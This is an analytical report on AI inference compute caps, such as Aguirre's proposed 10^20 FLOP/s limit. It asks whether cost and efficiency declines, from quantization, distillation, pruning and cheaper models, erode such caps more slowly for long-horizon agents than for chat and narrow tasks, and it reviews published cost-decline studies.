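# Do efficiency gains in AI inference reach long-running agents as fast as chat and narrow tasks?

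## Inference limits, efficiency gains and the three kinds of task

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a piece of code or an action in a web browser. Training is the separate and much longer computation that sets the model's internal numbers. Developers reduce the computation that inference needs every year, so work that once took a large cluster of chips later takes a small one. This weakens a fixed legal limit on computation, because the same amount of computation permits more capability each year. How much more may depend on the task. Most published rates of decline come from short tests, in which a model answers a question or solves a self-contained problem. Supporters of a limit are most concerned about agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over hours or days. If the computation that agents need falls more slowly, a fixed limit would constrain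 them for longer than the published rates suggest.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training, and the largest models have trillions of them. To produce a token, the model multiplies and adds using these numbers. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Many recent models use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for any given token. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so each token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters. Attention, which lets the model use earlier text when it processes a token, adds more operations the longer that text is.

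### Aguirre's proposal

Existing rules on AI computation concern training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the computation thresholds used by the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none imposes obligations based on inference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the resulting gap, in which a developer could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by using more computation each time the model runs.

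Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments cap the total compute going into any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the rate of computation at 10^20 FLOP/s, both adjustable. The caps are meant to stop AI from "being too powerful and operating too quickly". Aguirre concedes that computation is a very imperfect proxy for capability, but defends it because inspectors can measure it. Reporting would be required from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which puts the rate cap at about 100,000 of them.

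To define what counts toward the limits, Aguirre starts from every digital computation that could have changed a given output, including the training of the models involved, and calls the total Output Compute. The inference rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between that output and the previous one. For a model running steadily, he accepts the speed of the whole cluster as a shortcut. The definition counts operations performed, while the shortcut counts operations the hardware could perform, and some efficiency gains matter under only one of them.

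The count also depends on precision, the number of bits used for each number. A chip can run ten or more times faster at low precision, so Aguirre suggests counting 16-bit operations and converting the rest. The units are easy to mix up, even in his own examples. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which matches the 4-bit speed in Epoch AI's hardware figures rather than the 16-bit speed.

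Even people who want strict limits rarely propose a rate cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring chips, while letting people keep running existing models.

### What a cap buys

Let C be the cap in FLOP/s and u the utilisation, meaning the share of the counted operations that do useful work. Then

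tokens per second ≈ C × u / 2N

Under Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, a model with 100 billion active parameters could process at most 500 million tokens per second at full utilisation, because each token requires 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Real clusters run well below full utilisation. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes 5% to 30% for inference, which would reduce the figure to between 25 million and 150 million tokens per second. This reduction applies if the law limits a cluster's theoretical capacity, but if it limits the operations actually performed, utilisation (u) is close to 1.

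Input tokens also use up the allowance, and an agent may reread a long record of its own work before each short step. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second when each request has 8,000 input tokens, and 500 million when each has 128,000.

The cap allows 150 million tokens per second, enough for about 21 million copies of the model running at 7 tokens per second, which Aguirre takes as the pace of human thought. Aguirre's own estimate, that human-speed text takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, would allow only 10,000 to 100,000 copies. The difference comes from his figure of 560 trillion operations per token for the original GPT-4, which would require 280 trillion active parameters by the 2N rule. Epoch AI puts the later GPT-5 at 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so Aguirre's figure is probably about a thousand times too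 high.

The number of copies is also of little use until one knows how many tokens a job takes. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Even at a million tokens per task, the example above allows 150 such tasks every second, before counting the text that the agent rereads. At the other extreme, Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. One copy would need about 10^20 FLOP/s, the entire cap, to solve them as fast as a person. The useful measure is therefore compute per completed task, which depends only partly on compute per token.

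A rate limit restricts how fast a system works and how many copies can work together, but not how much work it can do given unlimited time. A project that needs ten times the computation takes ten times as long. Aguirre's separate cap on total compute partly closes this gap. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, or sooner once training is included. But the tally restarts whenever a person makes a significant change to the input, so a supervised system could carry on. Copies that never influence one another's outputs would also seem to count as separate systems, each with its own allowance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises a similar concern about caps on individual chips, which a developer could evade by splitting a large training run into many small ones.

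### The erosion rate

The erosion rate is the factor by which the compute needed to do a fixed task at a fixed success rate falls in a year. If the rate is r, after t years a fixed compute cap allows r^t times as much of that task as it did at the start.

Differences in r compound. After three years, a fixed cap allows 1,000 times as much work if r is 10x a year, but 27 times as much if r is 3x. Both rates are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose a dangerous agent would today need 1,000 times the capped rate to work at a dangerous speed. It would fit under the cap after three years at the faster rate of improvement, and after a little over six at the slower one. To keep the cap equally strict, a regulator would have to divide it by r every year.

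Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and remarks that a compute limit would not stay useful for very long if the same held for the most capable systems. He proposes an international agency that can lower the cap. Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty with training limits, because models trained at a given scale become more capable as algorithms and data improve. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, to slow that improvement directly.

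Prices are a poor proxy for the number of operations. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) found that the dollar cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems had roughly halved every few months. But dollar costs can fall because chips get cheaper or a provider accepts a thinner margin, and neither changes the number of operations.

### Chat, narrow and long-horizon tasks

There is no reason to expect one erosion rate for everything an AI system does. Three kinds of task are worth separating.

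- A chat task is a question that the model answers in one or a few replies: explaining a contract clause, say, or solving an exam problem. If the answer is wrong, the damage usually stops there.
- A narrow task is a bounded job of one kind, with a known format and few tools, such as pulling the totals out of invoices or turning a request into a database query. A developer can tune a small model for exactly that job.
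- A long-horizon agentic task is a goal that the system pursues over many dependent steps with tools. Migrating a company's software to a new database is one example. The agent has to find out what exists, plan, edit, test and recover from mistakes, and a wrong assumption on the first day can spoil the work of the third.

A long job can still be a narrow task repeated many times. An AI system that labels 100,000 customer complaints by topic may run for days and do work that would take a person months, but it handles each complaint separately, so an error on one does not affect the others. If the system must also revise its categories as it goes and keep old labels consistent with new ones, later steps start to depend on earlier ones and the job becomes more agentic. Many real jobs fall somewhere between narrow and agentic.

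Agents are usually measured by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, typically 50% or 80%. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model runs. The research organisation METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. The time a person needs is only a rough guide to how much a task's steps depend on each other, as the complaints example shows.

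### Which savings count against a cap

Developers lower the cost of inference in several ways, but only some of them reduce the number of operations that a cap would count. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, is the easiest to misjudge. In its common weight-only form, the weights are stored in memory as 4-bit numbers, but today's graphics chips convert them back to a format such as 16-bit before multiplying, as *StreamDQ* (2026) describes. The chip moves about a quarter as much weight data but does the same number of multiplications. *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture* (2026), a study of Huawei's Ascend chips, states that the method "does not reduce the actual computational workload". Full quantization also runs the arithmetic in low precision. The number of operations stays the same, though a law that converts everything to 16-bit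 equivalents would count each one for less.

Distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, lowers N directly. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that distillation separates the capability in use from the original training run, because the small model inherits performance that came from training the large one. Aguirre adds the large model's training to the small model's total, but the inference rate depends only on the small model.

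| Method | What developers do | Operations counted | Memory, speed or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-only quantization | Store weights in fewer bits, compute in 16 | No real change | Far less memory traffic |
| Full quantization | Compute in fewer bits as well | Same number; lower only after conversion to 16-bit equivalents | Less memory; faster on chips that support it |
| Pruning | Remove weights or whole parts of the model | Fewer if whole parts go; often unchanged if scattered weights merely become zero | Smaller model if the software skips the zeros |
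| Distillation | Replace a large model with a smaller one | Fewer, in line with active parameters | Less memory, lower price |
| Mixture-of-experts | Use some of the weights for each token | Fewer per token | All the weights still need memory |
| Prompt caching | Keep the results of text already processed | Fewer, when the same text recurs | More storage, lower price |
| Sparse or compressed attention | Consult fewer or condensed earlier tokens | Fewer for attention; the 2N part stays | Smaller store of past text |
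| Speculative decoding | Let a small model draft tokens for the large one to check | Slightly more | Faster output |

Prompt caching reuses the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a long text without reprocessing it. Ansari notes that the big commercial providers already report cached and uncached tokens separately, so an inspector could tell them apart.

All this assumes that the regulator counts operations, but counting chips may be easier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes tamper-proof FLOP caps built into chips as not yet deployable, and Aguirre's shortcut already equates the inference rate with the speed of the cluster. Under a limit on installed chips, anything that gets more tokens out of the same hardware weakens the cap, including memory savings that would not change an operations count.

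Efficiency gains that don't reduce the number of operations can still be large, because chips often wait for data. During prefill, when a model reads its input, it processes many tokens at once and keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decoding, when it writes, it must fetch the weights from memory again at every step. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) calculates that decoding for one to eight users performs 1 to 8 operations per byte fetched, on an H100 that could perform about 300. The maximum speed for a single user is therefore memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights, a rule that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to a 70-billion-parameter model. The weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits. On a chip with 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which is what Epoch AI's figures imply for Nvidia's GB200,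 quantizing the weights from 16 to 4 bits would raise the maximum from about 57 tokens per second to about 229 without reducing the number of operations.

The fourfold gain is an upper bound, and it shrinks as more users share the chip, because one fetch of the weights then serves all of them. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that a well-built implementation keeps nearly the full gain up to 16 or 32 simultaneous requests, after which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. On the Ascend chips, the speed-up never exceeded 1.48x because the converted weights made an extra trip through memory. Speculative decoding also shows the difference between the two kinds of limit. It adds operations, yet Epoch AI estimates that it raises overall throughput by 1.6 to 2 times. Better utilisation also helps when chips are the limit. Raising it from 5% to 30% would give six times the output from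 the same chips and model, though an operator can make that gain only once.

### Why the cap might hold longer against agents

The case for a slower erosion rate for agents runs in four steps:

1. The headline rates of decline come from short tests.
2. The methods behind those rates preserve scores on short tests better than they preserve breadth, reliability over many steps and coherence over long stretches of work.
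3. Dangerous agents need breadth, reliability and coherence.
4. So a fixed cap erodes more slowly for dangerous agents than the headline rates suggest.

The examples above fit the first step, at least: Aguirre's 2.5x comes from image recognition, and the halving in *Cost-of-Pass* comes from quantitative problems.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, an empirical claim about what a model loses when developers shrink it. That claim could be wrong because developers now direct their efficiency gains at agents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports an attention design that cuts both operations and memory, with a KV cache about 2% the size of a common baseline's at a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims that the successor model substantially lowers the cost barrier to running long-horizon agents at scale. This is a developer's description of its own product, but it shows that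 some engineering effort is going into making agents more efficient.

The third step is close to Aguirre's view that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high capability, high autonomy and great generality. He allows for exceptions, such as an expert virology system, which he writes should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. For dangers of that sort, the relevant rates are those for narrow tasks, and the argument is no reason to worry less.

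Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth does not quite follow, because a constant handicap would not slow the efficiency gains. Suppose an efficient model always needs three times as much extra compute on agent work as on chat. Agents would need more compute at every date, but their compute needs would fall just as fast. If efficiency improves 10x a year, a constant threefold handicap would delay the cap's erosion once, by about six months. The cap would erode at a slower rate for agents only if the handicap grew from year to year.

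## How fast costs have fallen, by kind of task

Nearly all the published rates of cost decline come from tests made up of separate questions, such as exam problems, puzzles and short programming exercises. Only one benchmark in the existing studies, a set of software repairs, resembles agent work. The cost of completing those repairs has fallen about as fast as the cost of answering science and mathematics questions, though that estimate is based on only 19 models. The existing studies don't show that agent work gets cheaper more slowly than tests made up of separate questions.

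Published rates of cost decline range from less than 2x to 900x a year. Much of the spread comes from how researchers define cost and which models they follow, so a comparison between kinds of task has to account for those choices.

### Price per token and price per completed task

AI companies charge by the token, which makes the price per token easy to look up. The price of a finished job also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails:

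cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

The division assumes that the user can recognise a failed attempt and try again with the same chance of success. The price per token and the price per task can move in opposite directions. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 50,000 tokens on a task. A newer one costs $2 per million but uses 400,000 tokens because it reasons at length before acting. If both succeed equally often, the price per token has fallen fivefold, but the price of the task has risen from $0.50 to $0.80 per attempt.

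For a cap on compute, the corresponding measure is operations per completed task. If a newer model uses a fifth of the operations per token but eight times as many tokens per task, each task takes 1.6 times the compute, and a fixed cap permits fewer tasks. A falling price per token is therefore weak evidence that a cap is becoming less restrictive, especially for agents, whose token use varies widely.

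The best-known figures are nevertheless prices per token. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of matching an older model's benchmark score had fallen, by fitting a trend to the prices of the cheapest models that had reached that score by each later date. Across six benchmarks, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell by a factor of 40 a year.

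These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the data end in February 2025. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist. The highest rate, close to 900x for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is also uncertain because its trend line is based on four models released within seven months.

All six tests are short, and none is agentic. They are GPQA Diamond; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects; two sets of competition mathematics problems; HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises; and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. HumanEval is the closest to a narrow task.

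Prices have fallen at widely different rates across benchmarks, even for matching the same model. Epoch AI's fitted prices imply that the price of matching GPT-4's performance fell by about 16x a year on MMLU, 36x on HumanEval, 40x on GPQA Diamond, and between 70x and 80x on the harder mathematics set and in Chatbot Arena. The periods measured differ by some months, which accounts for part of the spread. Because the rates vary so much among short tests, a low rate on one agentic benchmark would not be enough to show that costs fall more slowly for agents in general.

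### The cheapest way to reach a score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on the test by the cheapest available token price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025 recovered from archived web pages. The count includes input, output, reasoning and cached tokens, so longer reasoning raises the price of a run.

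They then fitted a regression for each benchmark:

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time, and the logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), so a percentage point counts for more near the top and bottom of the scale. β₂ measures how fast the price changes at a constant score. If t is in years, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates leave out any model that an earlier model had already beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond and on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, the price fell 5x to 10x a year. When they included all models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. The main estimates are more relevant to a cap, since a developer with a limited compute allowance would look for the most efficient model available.

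These rates are far below Epoch AI's. Gundlach and colleagues point to token counts, which rose as reasoning models spread and offset part of the fall in token prices. Their data also start later, after what may have been an unusually fast early phase, and include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate still depends a good deal on the choice of test. They report that *Cost-of-Pass*, which also measures the cost of correct answers, found a decline of 24.5x a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23x on another.

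In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI reported a faster fall in cost in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, about 13x a year since 2023. They also count the tokens used, and they take the cheapest model that reaches a given score at each date. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese press account, lists the five benchmarks as GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME, the first three tiers of the research-level mathematics test FrontierMath, a set of chess puzzles, and Mystery Game Puzzles. "Completing a task" here means answering a question or solving a puzzle, and none of the five benchmarks resembles a long agentic job.

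Costs fell more slowly on the game tests (39% to 43% a quarter, or 7x to 10x a year) than on mathematics (50% to 52% a quarter, or 16x to 19x a year). One possible reason is that developers train models heavily on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and have less reason to train them on chess puzzles. If so, the rate for agents would depend partly on how much developers train models on agent work, and it could change quickly when they shift their attention.

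Pplware also reports the study's stated limitations. The data cover only three years, there are several reasonable ways to average them, and developers may train models specifically for well-known tests. Real users don't switch to the cheapest model whenever one appears, so they save less than the trend implies.

### Harder questions have become cheaper faster

Agent work is hard for current models, and one might expect hard work to get cheaper more slowly. Within GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite. They sorted models into bands by score and followed the cheapest model in each band. The price fell 31x a year in the highest band and only 1.7x in the lowest. (The band from 40% to 60% gave no good fit, because of a sudden drop in price that they put down to competition.)

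The same pattern appears among open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so several companies can host the same one, and its price should stay fairly close to the cost of running it. Shrinking profit margins are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may use distillation and mixture-of-experts designs more in highly capable models. Both would reduce the number of operations that count toward a cap.

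Gundlach and colleagues find that, among open models, ordinary designs that use all their weights for every token are the most cost-efficient at low scores but stop improving at an error rate of about 40%. At higher scores, mixture-of-experts models are the most cost-efficient. These models also tend to be newer and may owe their advantage to better data or training, so Gundlach and colleagues do not treat the comparison as causal.

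How fast the cost of an ability falls may depend more on how recently models reached it than on how difficult it is. Emberson and Roodman found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by 66% a quarter on average (about 75x a year). Two years later, the decline has slowed to 32% a quarter (less than 5x a year). The pattern is clear in three of their five benchmarks. Models generally reached the high score bands later than the low ones, so a study that sorts results by score also sorts them by how recently models reached that score.

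In one example from the early phase, the cost of reaching 81.25% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, or at least 80x a year. An OpenAI model from early 2025 reached that score for about $0.30 per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna later did so for about $0.0004.

Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports an explanation that Emberson and Roodman consider plausible but did not test. The first company to offer a new ability can charge a premium until competition and better engineering bring the price down. To the extent that this is true, some of the early fall in price reflects lower profit rather than fewer operations.

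These results are evidence against expecting agents to lag because their work is difficult. Long-horizon abilities are new, so if they follow this pattern, their cost should now be falling quickly. The results are weaker evidence about task length. A model in a higher band answers more of the science questions correctly, but each question is still a short task with the same number of dependent steps. Hard questions could therefore get cheaper quickly while long jobs do not.

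### Software repairs

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark in these studies that comes close to agent work. It consists of real software problems that people reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model has to change the code to fix them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given score on it fell at about the same rate as on GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME.

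This estimate uses 21 price points from 19 models, compared with 138 from 93 models for GPQA Diamond, and its margin of error is much wider. The similar average is some evidence that costs are not falling much more slowly for agents. But with so few models, even a real twofold or threefold difference in the annual rate could easily go unnoticed.

A second comparison gives a little more support to the view that coding has kept pace. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores rose, both with and without holding the cost of the run constant. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast with cost held constant, so roughly half of the measured progress accompanied higher spending. Holding cost constant made much less difference on SWE-bench Verified and AIME. The researchers suggest that scores on both had benefited from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives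 a reward for success, since this can raise scores without directly raising the cost of running the model.

SWE-bench Verified is still a limited stand-in for a long-horizon task. Each item is one reported problem in one codebase. The model may take many steps and use tools, and its early mistakes can spoil its later work, but it does not have to keep a project coherent for days or decide what to work on next. The benchmark falls between the narrow and long-horizon categories, probably nearer to narrow.

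### Average prices and suspect benchmarks

Zhu (2026) gives a much lower estimate in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of how a statistical agency might build a price index for AI services. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores, then regressed the log of the price per token on capability and the month. The month effects show how the price of a constant level of capability changed across the whole market.

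From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (0.51 in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89). An index that follows each model's own price from month to month fell by only 0.07 in natural logarithms, because providers seldom cut the price of an existing model. Nearly all the improvement comes from new models, which cost about as much as the ones they surpass.

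Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, although the interval for those months includes both a modest fall and a modest rise.

Part of the gap between Zhu's 1.7x and Emberson and Roodman's 13x arises because Zhu's index averages over hundreds of offers, while Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. A few very cheap new models can sharply cut the lowest price while barely moving the average. But when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell only about 1.6x a year above the median capability of January 2025 and 2.3x above the 75th percentile. The price fell faster at the higher threshold, as it did on GPQA Diamond, though the 2.3x is very uncertain.

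For a cap, the cheapest capable model matters more than the average offer. Zhu's most useful contribution here is therefore an audit of the benchmark scores.

Zhu put older and newer models on one scale using ten "anchor" benchmarks used to test both. Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, could have raised later models' scores on some anchors above what their general ability warrants. To look for this, Zhu checked whether models with the same estimated capability scored differently on each anchor depending on their release year. Zhu could check nine of the ten anchors, and six showed such a difference, a possible sign of contamination.

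Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. The rate of price decline changed a great deal:

| How Zhu treats error in the capability estimates | Fall per year, all ten anchors | Fall per year, six suspect anchors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Method chosen in advance | 0.51 in logs (1.7x) | 0.34 (1.4x) |
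| Standard correction for measurement error | 0.75 (2.1x) | 0.35 (1.4x) |
| No correction | 0.89 (2.4x) | 0.38 (1.5x) |

The estimated rate of price decline can change even when the ranking of models doesn't, because a price index depends on the distances between models. If three models keep their order but the newest turns out to be only slightly better than the second, rather than far better, then buyers gained less capability for their money and the quality-adjusted price fell less than the original scores implied. Removing the suspect anchors roughly halved the estimated value of a given gain in capability under two of the three methods.

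Zhu cautions that the warning sign does not prove contamination, because models from different years differ in more ways than their exposure to test questions. The change in the rate is also too uncertain to count as a finding under the method chosen in advance. Even so, two of the six estimates in the table, both with the suspect anchors removed, have intervals that include zero decline.

Contamination could similarly bias studies that track the cheapest model, even though they don't use Zhu's scale. A small new model that was trained on the test questions can match an older model's score without matching its ability, and the study then records a large fall in cost. This would make the published rates of decline too high for chat tasks as well. Contamination is therefore a reason to think a fixed cap might hold longer in general, but not a particular reason to expect agents to fall behind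 chat.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed tasks but could not establish whether it had fallen. The central estimates range from a fall of 0.58 a year in logs to a rise of 0.79, depending on the method and the months covered. All twelve intervals Zhu reports, for the rates and for their differences from a simpler index, include zero.

The token counts are the main weakness of Zhu's analysis. The company Artificial Analysis measured how many output tokens each model used on a fixed set of tests in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. Two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count. The counts also leave out input tokens, which can make up most of an agent's cost. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a result for completed tasks, but Zhu withdrew it in the November 2026 version, saying that the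 data do not establish it.

This uncertainty does not contradict the 13x figure. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Emberson and Roodman's data, and Zhu says the completed-task data cannot be used to test the 13x decline.

Agent work has little weight in Zhu's scale. Two of its tests, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, are meant to reflect economically valuable work, but only eleven models have scores on the first and twelve on the second, and neither test serves as an anchor.

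### From prices to operations

Price is an imperfect proxy for compute because it also reflects profit margins and chip prices, and Gundlach and colleagues try to correct for changes in both. They use open-weight models, where competition should keep margins thin, and divide the price decline by the improvement in hardware performance per dollar. This leaves a decline of about 3x a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

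This is probably the closest of these studies' figures to the erosion rate for a cap on operations. It may still be too high, because it includes savings from busier chips and quantized weights, which lower the price without reducing the operations per token.

Gundlach and colleagues could not repeat the calculation for software repairs, because nearly all the models with scores on SWE-bench Verified were closed. The 3x figure therefore applies to science and mathematics questions, and no comparable figure exists for anything close to agent work. Coding and chat look similar only in raw prices, where a change in profit margins could hide a difference in compute.

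The missing figure matters outside the debate on caps too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends partly on how fast the compute needed for already automated research tasks falls. Research of that kind is largely agentic, but Tadepalli has to estimate the rate from other work:

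| What researchers measured | Fall per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, inferred from prices | 3.2x | 1/2 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1/6 |
| Compute for a fixed accuracy at image recognition | 2.5x | 1/6 |
| Training-efficiency gains that do not depend on a model's scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1x | 1/6 |

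The weighted average is 0.92 a year in natural logs, or about 2.5x a year. None of the four rows involves agents. The first is from Gundlach and colleagues, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. The other three are for training efficiency. Tadepalli says this is not the relevant quantity but includes it because researchers measured it directly in operations over about a decade.

The result is sensitive to this choice. Tadepalli calculates that uncertainty about the rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether such an acceleration would occur, more than all the other inputs combined. If efficiency improved half as fast for research agents as for science questions, the estimate would be quite different.

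Tadepalli also gives one reason why raw prices can fall so much faster than algorithms improve. A developer can train a small model for longer than would otherwise be sensible, which raises the one-time cost of training but makes every later use cheaper. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can reduce inference compute about tenfold. A limit that applies only to inference would probably encourage this.

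In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6x in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6x. The first figure uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. If a capped cluster improved in line with these figures, each unit of its theoretical speed would support about 1.8 times as much agent work after a year, with no change to the models. This gain would weaken only a cap on installed chips. Without a matching figure for chat, it is unclear which kind of work gained more, but the agentic figure suggests that agents have also benefited from newer hardware.

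### The rates by kind of task

The table lists the main estimates. The studies use different methods and cover different periods, so only rows from the same study allow a fair comparison of tasks.

| Kind of task | Test | Fall in cost per year at constant quality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Science questions | 40x per token, at GPT-4's level, to the end of 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Chat | Science and mathematics questions | 5x to 10x per benchmark run; about 3x from algorithms | Gundlach and colleagues |
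| Chat | Mathematics questions | 16x to 19x per question | Emberson and Roodman, via Pplware |
| Chat | Chess and other game puzzles | 7x to 10x per puzzle | Emberson and Roodman, via Pplware |
| Narrow | Short programming exercises | About 36x per token, at GPT-4's level, to mid-2024 | Calculated from Epoch AI's fitted prices |
| Mixed, mostly short | Scale built from 64 benchmarks | 1.7x per token; no clear result per task | Zhu |
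| Between narrow and agentic | Software repairs | Similar to science and mathematics, with a wide margin of error | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Long-horizon agentic | None | No estimate | None |

None of these studies isolates long-horizon tasks. The closest comparison, between software repairs and exam questions in Gundlach and colleagues' data, shows no sign that costs fall more slowly for repairs, but it includes too few models and the repairs are too short to settle much. The cost trends do not yet show that agents gain efficiency more slowly, so any argument that they do has to rest on what happens to models when developers make them cheaper.

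Suitable tasks are also scarce. METR's suite includes some longer work, and Tadepalli uses it to estimate how fast AI capability grows, but takes the efficiency rate from elsewhere. Of the 96 tasks in that sample with measured human times, only 15 take a person more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. A cost series built on them would cover work much longer than exam questions, but not projects that last for weeks.

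## What quantization and pruning do to agents

The argument for a longer-lasting cap assumes that cheaper models keep their scores on short tests but lose the abilities that agents need. Researchers can test this directly by comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself. So far the results support the assumption better for pruning than for quantization. Agents with 4-bit weights usually complete about as many tasks as the 16-bit originals, though some make far more mistakes. Pruning reduces performance more, and in the broadest comparison it does so more on agent tasks than on simpler tests of tool use.

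### How quantization works

To quantize a group of weights, software chooses a step size called the scale, divides each weight by it and rounds the result to a whole number. It then stores the whole numbers and the scale. When the model runs, the chip multiplies the two to get back an approximate weight:

q = round(w / S)

restored weight = q × S

In a simple version, the scale S is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits. With four bits, the weights become whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest weight is 0.70, the scale is 0.10, and a weight of −0.31 is stored as −3, which the chip converts back to −0.30. The table shows four made-up weights quantized this way at different precisions.

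| Original weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −0.309 | −0.30 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest possible rounding error is half the scale. That is about 0.003 at 8 bits, 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.35 at 2 bits, where only three values remain (−0.70, 0 and 0.70).

One unusually large weight increases the scale and makes every other weight that shares it less accurate. Software therefore divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 128, each with its own scale. AWQ and GPTQ, the two methods that appear most often in studies of agents, also run sample text through the model first. AWQ uses the text to find and protect the weights that matter most. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the errors so far.

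### How pruning works

The simplest form of pruning, magnitude pruning, zeroes every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the four weights above become 0.70, −0.31, 0 and 0.

A small weight can still matter if it multiplies a large input, so the pruning method Wanda also considers the typical size of the input. Another method, SparseGPT, adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Both can remove weights anywhere in the model (unstructured pruning) or two out of every four neighbouring weights (2:4 pruning), a regular pattern that lets some chips skip the removed weights. Structured pruning removes whole channels or layers and leaves an ordinary smaller model. It is the surest way to reduce the operations that would count toward a cap.

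### Why rounding mostly changes close decisions

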